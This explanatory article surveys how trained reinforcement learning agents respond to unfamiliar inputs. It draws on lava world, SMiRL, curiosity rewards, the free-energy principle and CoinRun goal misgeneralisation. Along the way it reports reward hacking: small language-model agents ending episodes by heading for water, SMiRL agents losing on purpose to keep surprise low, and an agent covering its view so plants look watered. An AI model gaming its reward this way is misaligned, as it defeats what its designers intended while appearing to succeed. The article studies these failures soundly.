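# How Reward and Training Shape What Learned Systems Do with Unfamiliar Inputs

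## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and how a system can respond

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by reward. Designers write a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour. The system tries actions, and a training algorithm changes it so that its scores rise. Engineers have used the approach for board games and robots, and companies now use it as one stage in training large language models. No training run covers everything, so the system eventually meets something its training left out. It may then carry on as before, treat the observation as a mistake, undo the change, investigate, or stop and ask. Researchers still dispute how much of that response comes from the reward, and how much from the course of training or the system's uncertainty.

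### One agent and a bridge that moves

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a very small example of the problem. An agent moves one cell at a time on a grid no larger than ten by ten. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step. Each run from the starting position, called an episode, lasts at most 100 steps. In the version called lava world, a lake of lava lies between the agent and the goal, with a bridge across it. The bridge stays in the same place throughout training but is one cell higher or lower at test.

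The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Here the policy is a small neural network. The standard objective, as given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards from the first step to the last. The training distribution is the set of situations that occur in training and how often each one occurs. In lava world, training uses a single layout. Moving the bridge is a distribution shift, which means that later situations differ from those in training. The first picture of the moved bridge is an unfamiliar input, a single observation that was rare or absent in training. The usual measure of the damage is the generalisation gap, which is performance in the training environments minus performance in the test environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement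 Learning* (2021) defines this gap formally.

The agent can observe that the bridge has moved, because it receives a number for every cell of the grid, but its policy may not use those numbers. As long as the bridge stays in place, a policy that steers by the position of the lava and one that repeats a memorised string of moves can earn exactly the same reward. When the bridge moves at test, the memorised moves can lead into the lava. Leike and colleagues describe two policies that would survive: one senses the lava and steers around it, and the other keeps as far from the lava as the training layout allows, in case something changes. The two learning algorithms they tried, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but struggled to reach the maximum on the group of tasks that includes lava world.

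Leike and colleagues gave each environment a second, hidden score for what the designers really want. In lava world the two scores are identical, so a wrong reward function cannot explain the failure there. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on the same kind of task. They scored far below zero before training on it, but during training their reward rose steadily and their validation scores rose with it. Training on the task therefore helps, but Leike and colleagues point out that an agent trained on many variants of the lake no longer has to generalise very far.

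Distribution shifts and unfamiliar inputs usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: the starting situation, the way the agent observes it, the mechanism that carries out the policy, the way the world responds to actions, and the way it gives out reward. One example combines the first two. An agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, but the camera image has been mirrored, so the agent still sees "left" 70 per cent of the time. Its observations are all familiar even though they are now false, and it can't detect the change until it moves and sees its movements reversed. It is more ordinary for an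 input to be unfamiliar without any shift, as when a rare event happens in a world whose rules have stayed the same.

### Surprise, and two meanings of "error"

Surprise can be defined as the negative logarithm of the probability that a system's model gave to what the system then observed. In base two, an event with probability one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and an event with probability one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 definitions from research on the brain, including this one. A large value means that the model gave the observation a low probability, but it does not determine how the system should respond.

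Part of the trouble is that the word "error" has two meanings, and the same observation can fit either one. An error can be a fault, such as a broken sensor or a corrupted record, which it makes sense to remove or discount. It can also be a prediction error, the gap between what a model predicted and what happened, which the model uses to learn.

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) tested how people learn when a surprising event signals a lasting change and when it is a one-off. People in their experiment placed a shield on a circle to block the next ball from a hidden cannon. In some blocks of the game, the cannon pointed at one spot for a while and then swung to another without warning. In other blocks, its aim only drifted, but occasionally a stray ball landed anywhere on the circle. A ball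 far from the shield was a big surprise in both types of block, but players should move the shield a long way after the cannon swings and hardly at all after a stray ball, and they did. Surprise alone had no consistent effect on how much people learned from a miss, but its interaction with the type of block had a strong effect.

Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, found the same reversal in a task with colours. Pupil dilation was associated with more learning after a lasting change and less after a one-off outlier. They give the example of a bad meal at a familiar restaurant, which is poor evidence about the next visit if the regular chef is out sick.

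When the world sometimes changes abruptly, an exact rule gives the best mix of the two readings. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the ideal learner combines a belief that adds the observation to what it already believed with one that discards the old belief and starts again from the observation. The weight on starting again is *mS* / (1 + *mS*), where *m* = *p* / (1 − *p*), *p* is the chance of a change at any step, and *S* is how many times more probable the observation is under a fresh start than under the old belief. With *S* = 9, the weight is one half if the chance of change is one in ten, and about 8 per cent if it is one in a hundred. If the learner assumes change is impossible, the weight is always zero.

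### Five responses

In psychology, *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) classifies how scientists and students respond to data that contradict their theories. A person can ignore the data, reject them, exclude them from the theory's domain, put off explaining them, reinterpret them, make minor changes to the theory, or give up one of its core beliefs. According to the paper, the response depends on whether the person finds the data believable, thinks they can be explained, and thinks the theory has to change.

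That list is about beliefs. Observers mostly know an artificial system by its actions, so a list of behaviours is more useful:

- The system carries on as before. The lava-world agent that repeats its memorised moves does this, and it may not register that anything is different.
- It explains the input away, reading the evidence so that its existing belief survives. In one study that Chinn and Brewer cite, 45 per cent of chemistry undergraduates put down their own correct but unexpected results to error.
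- It restores the expected state. Another of the gridworlds has tomato plants that dry out at random, and the agent is supposed to water them again. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. So an agent can restore the world, or only its view of the world.
- It investigates, spending effort or reward to find out what the input means.
- It holds back and asks. Leike and colleagues describe a method in which the agent infers what its designers intended and queries a human where the intention is unclear. For a language model, holding back can take the form of abstention: declining to answer, or saying "I don't know".

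A single act can fit two of these responses. Chinn and Brewer describe a lesson on electric circuits in which most of the class believed that a light bulb uses up current. The teacher put a meter on each side of the bulb, and the two readings matched. Some students said the apparatus was broken and wanted to change the bulb and then the battery. Changing the battery might be a repair, meant to bring back the readings they expected, or it might be a good experiment. To tell which, one would have to see what they did when the new battery gave the same result.

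### Two meanings of "learning"

People use "learning" for two different ways a system's behaviour can change. During training, an algorithm alters the weights, the numbers inside the neural network. After training, the system's behaviour can still change even if the weights stay fixed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes for simplicity that training and deployment are separate phases of this kind.

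A system can adapt its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. In Murphy's general scheme, an agent keeps an internal state, updates it after each observation, and chooses its action from the updated state. The weights determine how the agent updates its state. For example, an agent that tries a door, finds nothing behind it and never returns to it in that episode has adapted without changing its weights. This is in-context adaptation, and Wibowo and colleagues count it as adaptation proper. For a language model, the text of the conversation so far serves as the memory.

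Some agents have little capacity to learn about an unfamiliar input as they act. The lava world agents used networks with two small hidden layers and kept almost no record of earlier steps, so they could react to a bridge in a new place but could not build up evidence about it over an episode.

### When is a strange door worth opening?

Suppose an agent can choose between two doors. The known door always gives a reward of 0.5. There is a 0.3 probability that the new door always gives 1; otherwise, it always gives 0. How many tries must the agent have left for the new door to be worth opening?

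With one try left the answer is plain: 0.5 beats 0.3. With *n* tries left, the agent can open the new door once and then stay with whichever door is better. If the new door is good, it collects *n*. If not, it loses one try and collects 0.5(*n* − 1) from the known door. The expected total is

0.3*n* + 0.7 × 0.5(*n* − 1) = 0.65*n* − 0.35,

against 0.5*n* for never looking.

| Tries left | Never open the new door | Open it once, then choose |
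|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |

Testing is the better choice when three or more tries remain. The doors and the reward for each try are the same in every row, and only the horizon, the number of tries remaining, changes.

Decision theorists call the benefit the value of information. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), which traces the idea to work by Howard in 1966, weighs the expected gain from a better policy against the expected loss from taking an action that currently looks worse. New knowledge matters only if it changes what the agent does. Here, trying the new door gives up 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in expected reward. The expected gain is 0.15 for each later try, because with probability 0.3 the agent switches doors and earns an extra 0.5. With probability 0.7 it returns to the old door and gains nothing from what it learned.

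The calculation depends on what kind of uncertainty the agent has. Doubt about whether the new door is a good one is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more evidence reduces, and a single look removes it. Suppose instead that the agent knows the new door gives a reward of 1 at random, 30 per cent of the time. The average reward on the first try is the same, but the agent has nothing to learn from opening the door, so opening it is a mistake at any horizon. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it gets all such trade-offs right, given the agent's starting probabilities and what it has seen so far.

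People are similarly sensitive to the horizon. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* describes the Horizon Task, in which players choose between two options of unknown value and have either one choice or six. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* compared short and long horizons in a similar game. Players with more choices ahead more often picked an option they knew less about over the one with the best expected payoff.

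### Three explanations of a response

One possible explanation for whether a system investigates something new is the objective it was trained on. Training pushes a policy towards the highest expected reward, so a well-trained policy should do whatever earns the most reward, which can be worked out from the rewards, the horizon and the possible environments. In the two-door example, increasing the number of tries from one to three makes an agent test the new door instead of ignoring it, without a separate curiosity drive. Critics of this explanation can point to lava world, where the objective clearly favours crossing the bridge at its new position, but training never scored the policy on that layout and so didn't force it to cross there.

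The second explanation, training history, addresses that gap. A policy receives reward only in situations that occur during training. Many policies can fit those rewards equally well yet behave differently elsewhere, and the order of the data, the algorithm, the random starting point and the network's biases determine which one the system learns. Ngo and colleagues expect behaviour on complex tasks to depend increasingly on how policies generalise to novel situations. They warn of failures such as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

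The same reward can lead to different behaviour even in training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes a gridworld where the agent must cross an island to a goal without touching the water, and loses a point with each step. The smaller models learned to head straight for the water, because they lost fewer points by ending the episode quickly than by wandering. With the same reward, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal for nearly the full score, about 45 points, but only from one random starting point. A defender of the objective explanation could reasonably reply that the other runs just hadn't finished optimising. But that wouldn't explain lava world, where a policy can be perfect in training and still fall into the lava afterwards.

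The remaining candidate is how the system represents its uncertainty, meaning which possibilities it allows for and how much probability it gives each. In the door example, lowering the chance that the new door is good from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the number of tries needed to make testing worthwhile from three to ten, even though the reward is unchanged.

An agent can also explain away evidence against its beliefs without being biased or stubborn. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) analyses cases where an observation shows that a central belief and a side assumption can't both be true, but not which is false. For example, an agent might be 99 per cent sure that the bridge never moves and, independently, 90 per cent sure that its camera works. The camera then shows the bridge in a new place. If every other combination fits the picture equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the agent 91 per cent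 sure that the bridge has not moved and only 8 per cent sure that the camera works. If it had started only 50 per cent sure about the bridge, its belief that the bridge is in the old place would drop to 9 per cent. Astronomers who trusted Newton's theory likewise kept it when they saw Uranus's odd orbit, proposed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. The same reasoning about Mercury's orbit led them to propose a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist.

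The three explanations overlap. Calculating expected reward requires probabilities over environments, and a learned system most likely gets those probabilities from its training. An agent that has seen one bridge in one place a million times has some reason for its 99 per cent probability. Experiments can still separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time: the reward or the horizon with beliefs held fixed, the order of training or the random seed with the reward held fixed, or the evidence about what is possible with the reward and training procedure held fixed.

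## Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise and agents rewarded for finding it

Reversing the sign of an agent's reward can show how much of its response comes from that reward. Researchers have come close to doing this with surprise. Some agents get more reward when their observations are predictable, and others when their observations are unexpected. Both kinds can learn without a task score. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, call such rewards intrinsic because they depend on how the agent's observations compare with one another, regardless of what those observations mean. Designers can use an intrinsic reward alone or add it to a task reward.

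### How SMiRL turns surprise into reward

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent that earns more for predictable observations. The name is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". The agent keeps a density model, which gives a probability to every possible state of the world on the basis of the states seen so far in the episode. Each step works like this:

1. The policy picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
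2. The agent receives a reward of log *p*(state), where *p* is the probability that the density model gave to that state beforehand.
3. The agent adds the state to its record of the episode and refits the model to the whole record.
4. The policy receives the state, the model's new parameters and the number of steps so far, and picks the next action.

The record starts afresh in each episode. After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

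With natural logarithms, the SMiRL reward is about −4.6 for a state of probability 0.01 and about −0.1 for a state of probability 0.9. A pure surprise-seeker's rewards have the opposite sign, so it gets about +4.6 for the rare state. Maximising the SMiRL reward over an episode reduces the entropy of the states the agent visits, making them less varied and more predictable.

The policy needs the model's parameters because the reward for a state depends on what came before it. The same state might have a reward of −4.6 early in an episode and −0.1 later, once the agent has visited it many times. A policy given only the state would lack the information that explains this change.

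In Tetris, the density model records the share of the episode so far in which a block has occupied each cell of the board. If a cell has been full one-tenth of the time, finding it full adds −2.3 to the reward and finding it empty adds −0.1. The total reward is the sum over all 40 cells. As long as the board has been mostly empty, a tall pile of blocks greatly lowers the agent's reward.

This reward can still favour a surprising action. Suppose each observation has probability 0.1 outdoors and 0.5 inside a shelter, but finding the shelter takes ten steps with observations of probability 0.01. Over ten steps, staying outdoors earns −23 and searching earns −46, but over a hundred steps they earn −230 and −108. As in the two-door example, the best choice depends on the horizon, and searching is better if the episode lasts at least 25 steps.

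### What the SMiRL agents did

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with ICM (the intrinsic curiosity module) and RND (random network distillation), which both reward an agent for observations it predicts badly. They also trained agents on the true task reward. They averaged the Tetris and Doom results over 6 random seeds and the robot results over 12.

The Tetris board was 4 cells wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths, and did as well as an agent whose reward penalised dying. The ICM and RND agents made a growing number of distinct block patterns instead of clearing rows, and their game scores got worse over time. In VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the player. SMiRL learned to dodge them, while the novelty-seeking agents again got worse.

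The simulated humanoid had to avoid falling in several settings. In one it started out sliding towards a cliff, and in another it stood on a pedestal while objects hit it. SMiRL reduced falls and learned to brace against the ground at the cliff edge. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal. On a treadmill they rolled around, which gave them more varied falls.

HauntedHouse is the closest of these tasks to the shelter example. Enemies chase the agent through hallways, and a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough during training to reach the safe room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting places the agent had rarely been, it learned to search for the doors. Its surprise was then higher early in the episode but much lower afterwards, so the surprise-minimising reward had favoured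 searching all along, even though the agent never learned to do it without the bonus. This is evidence that the course of training matters as well as the objective, although the bonus also changed the total reward during training.

SMiRL's good play also depended on how Berseth and colleagues set up the episodes, because a reward for predictability doesn't by itself favour staying alive if dying leads back to a familiar screen. In VizDoom, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, since the next one began in a similar starting state. The researchers prevented this by making the player invulnerable. In Tetris, agents could keep entropy low by quickly stacking pieces into a single tower and losing. The researchers therefore cleared the board after a loss but let the episode continue, so that the loss stayed in the agent's record. The small language models that headed straight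 for the water in the island gridworld had found a similar way out.

### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events keep producing new situations even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In a stable environment, little changes unless the agent takes a coordinated series of actions. They measured the difference by comparing the entropy of the states that SMiRL, RND and a random policy visited.

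| Environment | Random policy | RND | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Berzerk (an Atari game) | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |

In Tetris, random play produces nearly as much entropy as an agent that seeks it, so an agent rewarded for surprise can do well by letting the pieces pile up, while lowering entropy takes skill. The reverse is true in Berzerk, where SMiRL, which avoids surprise, gets entropy only slightly below the level of random play, while RND, which seeks surprise, gets it well above that level. Neither kind of agent does anything useful in an environment where it can earn nearly all the available reward without learning a skill.

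Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason. They argue that the real world is more like Tetris, because weather, other agents and accidents bring plenty of novelty. That seems right for a robot on a pedestal, but less so for an agent that has to find a rare object in a quiet building.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity rewards usually come from a prediction error. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a network predicts features of the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. In Random Network Distillation (RND), a network learns to predict the output of a second network whose random weights never change. In both, the reward is the size of the error. As the predictor improves on familiar places, the reward there shrinks, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new.

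Rewarding an agent for prediction error works badly when something is impossible to predict. A television showing random static produces large prediction errors however long the agent watches it, so the agent can keep collecting reward by watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tested random network distillation (RND), a curiosity reward based on prediction error, in a three-dimensional maze where the agent earned 1 point for finding a red box. The agent carried a television that it could watch at any time, and each viewing showed a new image of white noise. RND did worse than an agent with no curiosity reward, which averaged about 0.85 points over five runs. Le and colleagues then added a memory of past prediction errors and rewarded the agent only for errors that the memory failed to reproduce. This raised RND's score by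 about a quarter, to about 0.9.

Rewarding rarely visited states instead of prediction errors doesn't solve the problem of noise, because every screen of static is a state the agent has never seen before. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out that noisy regions are a reliable source of novelty as well as surprise.

Another fix is to reward learning progress, the amount by which prediction error falls. Suppose the error on the television stays at 1, while the error on a new room halves with each visit, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. If the reward is the raw error, an agent earns 100 points from a hundred viewings of the television but never more than 2 from the room, however often it visits. If the reward is the fall in error, the agent earns nothing from the television and up to 1 point from the room. Le and colleagues note that such methods take a lot of computation.

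Information gain is a more exact version of the same idea. It is the expected surprise of the next observation minus the part that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world works:

information gain = total expected surprise − irreducible expected surprise.

In the two-door example, opening the new door carries an expected surprise of 0.88 bits. If the door is either always good or always bad, opening it once shows the agent which, so the information gain is also 0.88 bits. If the door's outcome is random each time, the information gain is zero. An agent rewarded for raw surprise therefore expects the same reward in both cases, while an agent rewarded for information gain expects a reward only in the first.

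Information gain differs from the value of information. An agent rewarded only for information gain would open the new door even on its last try, when it can't use what it learns. This kind of curiosity helps with a task only when the facts it uncovers happen to matter for the task, or when the designers balance it against a task reward.

### The free-energy principle and the dark room

SMiRL was inspired by the free-energy principle, a theory of living things associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. To stay alive, an organism has to keep itself within a fairly small range of states in which it is warm enough, fed and hydrated. Its average surprise over time must therefore be low under a model in which those states are probable.

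Surprise is often too hard to compute directly, because it requires adding up every hidden cause that could have produced an observation. The theory therefore uses variational free energy, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, explain as an upper bound on surprise. It can be written as

*F* = *D*[*q*(*x*), *p*(*x* | *o*)] − log *p*(*o*).

Here *o* is the observation, *x* is its hidden cause, *q* is the organism's belief about the cause, and *p* is its model. *D* measures how far the belief is from the one Bayes' rule gives. It is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than the surprise, −log *p*(*o*). An organism can reduce *F* by perception, which brings its belief closer to the Bayesian one, or by action, which produces observations that its model makes probable. Friston's school calls this active inference.

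The best-known objection to the theory that organisms minimise surprise is that they would then find a dark, quiet room and stay there, whereas animals play and explore. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debated this objection as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton, in the role of an information theorist, presented it as a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often different sensations occur, the dark room is the best place to be. If it depends on the organism's interpretation of the world, and any interpretation is allowed, the theory can accommodate any behaviour and becomes true by definition.

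Friston replied that the principle concerns surprise relative to the organism's model, whereas the dark room minimises the entropy of the sensations themselves. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 equally among 20 scenes outside the room. Each moment in the dark then has a surprise of 4.6, even though nothing changes, while each moment outside has a surprise of only 3.0, even though the scene keeps changing. This animal should leave the room. Animals that evolved to live in caves have a different model and should stay.

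Friston's reply answers the objection in its usual form, and *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives much the same answer to a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. This answer works only if the animal still finds darkness improbable after sitting in it for a while. If the animal refitted its model to its recent experience, as SMiRL does, darkness would soon become the most probable observation and the surprise would fall towards zero. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) supplies the missing assumption that the agent's goal priors, its beliefs about which outcomes it will reach, "are fixed and do not depend on sensory input".

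### Whether the principle or the priors do the work

Thornton illustrated the difficulty with four imaginary camera robots at a football match. All four minimise surprise and see the same patch of pink in the corner of the image, but they respond differently because each works out probabilities in its own way. The first relies on how light falls on solid objects, so it moves around to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second treats images made of blobs as normal, so it does nothing. The third finds patches without texture improbable, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth knows about football and the world in general, so it recognises the patch as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

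Friston answered that only one of the robots would have the lowest average free energy in the long run, and that evolution, or a designer, would select that one. On this view, the priors also come from the principle, applied over a longer timescale. Clark, a philosopher, accepted that selection would narrow the choice but thought someone would still have to specify the environment, the robot's job in it and the period over which to average free energy. Clark also suspected that much of what people do reflects accidents of evolution and culture that the principle doesn't predict.

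In a small experiment with SMiRL, Berseth and colleagues loaded the density model with a picture of a Tetris board before the episode began. With one picture the agent built a box pattern, and with another it built a checkerboard. The algorithm, the game and the sign of the reward stayed the same, and only the initial expectations differed.

Priors have so much power here because they act as a reward function. Schwartenbeck and colleagues define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its probability under the agent's goal priors, so an agent with a high prior probability of being fed gets a high reward for being fed. A designer who is free to choose the priors can produce almost any preference, including a preference for lively rooms, and describe the result as surprise minimisation.

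Preferences may explain why an animal leaves the dark room, but not why it would look for information. Schwartenbeck and colleagues derive one kind of exploration from the gap between the outcomes an agent is likely to reach and those it wants. When several outcomes are about equally desirable, the agent does best by visiting all of them, which they suggest is why people like variety more in chocolate bars than in cars. This gives the agent a reason to vary its outcomes, but not a reason to gather evidence.

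For that, active inference uses another quantity, expected free energy, to score plans:

expected free energy = −(expected log probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences) − (expected information gain).

A plan has lower expected free energy, and is therefore better, if it leads to preferred outcomes or teaches the agent something. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that expected free energy solves the dark-room problem because it includes prior preferences about what the agent will sense.

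Millidge and colleagues examined where the information term in expected free energy comes from. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from the prior, which stops an agent from overreacting to a single observation. When they extended the formula to future observations in what they considered the most natural way, the penalty remained and counted against plans from which the agent would learn a lot, so this extension discourages exploration. Expected free energy is the same extension with the expected information gain subtracted. Exploration therefore doesn't follow just from minimising free energy into the future.

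Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), who support active inference, have since proved in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that an agent can minimise ordinary variational free energy and still plan by expected free energy if its model includes extra terms called epistemic priors. One makes a future more probable in the model the more it would teach the agent about how the world works. Another favours states that give clear observations. They tested the approach in three environments, including a T-shaped maze where a cue shows which arm holds the reward, and concluded that the epistemic priors are necessary and sufficient for the information-gathering that distinguishes active inference from standard planning by inference.

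A follow-up paper, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), showed that these priors were not enough for good planning. The agent also needs a planning correction, which turns ordinary inference into a search for a good policy. In three grid worlds, agents with both the priors and the correction did better than agents that lacked either one. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning how their world works, and describes the strategy as "we keep the objective and change the model".

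The reply to the dark-room objection therefore rests mainly on the priors. The principle supplies a common measure for perception, action and learning, but the agent's preferences determine which room it prefers, and its epistemic priors determine whether it looks for information. As a defender could point out, every theory of rational action needs some starting beliefs and preferences. But people who explain behaviour by preferences and beliefs don't usually claim that a single imperative to avoid surprise is enough.

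The principle is also hard to test by watching how animals behave. A comment on the forum page *It's Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error* notes that almost any agent will seem to seek predictability once it has learned its environment, because it keeps returning to what it likes. For example, someone who eats the same few meals may simply enjoy them.

### An agent that learns which sign to use

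If rewarding low surprise and rewarding high surprise each work only in some environments, an agent could try both and keep the better one. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built such an agent, S-Adapt, in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses which of the two the agent will be rewarded for. This simple learning rule favours the option that has worked better so far but sometimes tries the other.

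The bandit needs its own measure of success, and the agent receives no task reward. Hugessen and colleagues used the size of the agent's effect on entropy:

feedback = |entropy with the agent − entropy with a random agent| / entropy with a random agent.

For example, if a random agent produces an entropy of 100, a surprise-seeker that raises it to 150 gets feedback of 0.5, and a surprise-avoider that lowers it to 90 gets 0.1. The bandit will come to choose surprise-seeking more often. The idea is that a random agent has no control over its surroundings, so entropy far above or below the random agent's is a sign of control.

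In a still maze, agents that always minimised surprise learned to stand in place, and agents that always maximised it learned to reach the exit. S-Adapt came to prefer high surprise and also reached the exit. In Tetris it came to prefer low surprise and solved the game. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, it also chose low surprise and caught more than half of them, because catching butterflies makes the scene change less. Hugessen and colleagues averaged these results over five seeds.

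S-Adapt picks the sign that gives it more control over entropy, which is not always the more useful one. In a small or crowded field, a random agent bumps into most of the butterflies by accident, so S-Adapt learned to avoid them because that was the best way to differ from the random agent. At intermediate densities, it kept switching between the two signs. In the simplified Atari game Freeway, it matched an agent trained on the score. In two others, Space Invaders and Seaquest, random agents and agents trained on the score produced similar entropy, so controlling entropy gave little guidance about how to play.

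A successor from July 2026 replaces the switch with a single reward. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching signs changes the agent's goal even when the environment stays the same, which makes learning harder. Their agent, PRIME, aims for

information gain − λ × irreducible uncertainty,

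where λ sets the weight of the second term. In a place the agent doesn't yet understand, the first term is large and the agent explores. Once it has learned how the place works, the first term disappears and the agent prefers actions with more predictable results. Seeking surprise and avoiding it become two phases of one objective.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on small versions of the butterfly and maze tasks, with 15 seeds. They compared it with methods including Disagreement, which rewards an agent for going where several predictors disagree. The maze column gives the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes, averaged over seeds.

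| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL failed in the maze, as the dark-room objection would predict for an agent without preferences. RND did well on both tasks with its ordinary settings, even though the butterflies' random movement should have distracted it. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest that the noise in these environments is nearly uniform, in which case prediction error is a good guide to what the agent can still learn. So a curiosity reward can work in a noisy environment, but it fails when the noise is concentrated somewhere the agent can go and stay, as with a television.

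PRIME's success in the maze didn't last, and by the end of training it reached the exit in only 4 per cent of episodes. The agent trained on the task reward kept succeeding in 14 of 15 seeds. Furutanpey and Dustdar had predicted PRIME's decline, reasoning that once the agent knows the maze, it has nothing more to learn from reaching the exit. They propose saving the agent at its peak and then training it on a task.

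The butterfly result also depends on what PRIME counts as new. PRIME estimates information gain by counting how often the agent has taken each action in each situation, and the description of a situation includes the number of butterflies left. Catching one moves the agent into a less familiar situation, which earns a larger bonus. Furutanpey and Dustdar identify this as the main source of novelty in the task. If the counts left out the number of butterflies, the agent would lose this reason to catch them.

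## CoinRun: an agent that runs past the coin when it is moved

CoinRun is a side-scrolling computer game for testing whether trained agents can handle levels they have never seen. A program generates the levels. The character starts at the left and dies if it touches an obstacle such as lava or a monster. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes the original game, in which a single coin at the end of each level provides the only reward.

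Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. For the test, they put it at a random place that the agent could reach.

The agents still ran to the right, got past the obstacles as skilfully as before, and generally ignored the coin on their way to the end of the level. In the recordings on the page *coinrun videos*, the agent still dodges monsters but gets no reward before time runs out.

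The agent did not turn back or search for the moved coin. The training algorithm trains an "actor", which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. If the critic had linked reward to the coin, it would have given a lower estimate for an end wall without a coin.

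The network may still have detected the coin. Maps of the pixels that affected the critic's estimate sometimes highlighted it, though they highlighted the end wall at least as much. The agent had no memory and chose each action from a single frame. It could have turned towards a coin in view, but it could not compare this level with earlier ones or work out over many steps that something was wrong.

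### What makes it a failure of goals

Unlike the lava-world agent, which repeats its memorised moves and so fails when the bridge moves, the CoinRun agent stays competent but uses its skill for the wrong thing. This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues define as earning little reward in a new environment because the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward function, *R*′, from the intended one, *R*.

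To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

*p*(τ, agent) = the sum over reward functions *R* of *p*(τ | *R*) × prior(*R*)

*p*(τ, device) = the sum over fixed rules *d* of *p*(τ | *d*) × prior(*d*)

The first explanation is that something was pursuing a reward function, and it averages over the possible reward functions. The second is that a mechanical rule without a goal produced the behaviour. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward at test and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

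Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had scripted themselves. One path led efficiently to the spot where the goal used to be. Its surprise was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which made an agent almost certain. Another path wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. Its surprise was 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, so the probability of an agent was only about 7 per cent. Because the paths were scripted, the test checks the definition but doesn't show that a CoinRun network contains anything like a goal. The researchers also say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

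The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, even though the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

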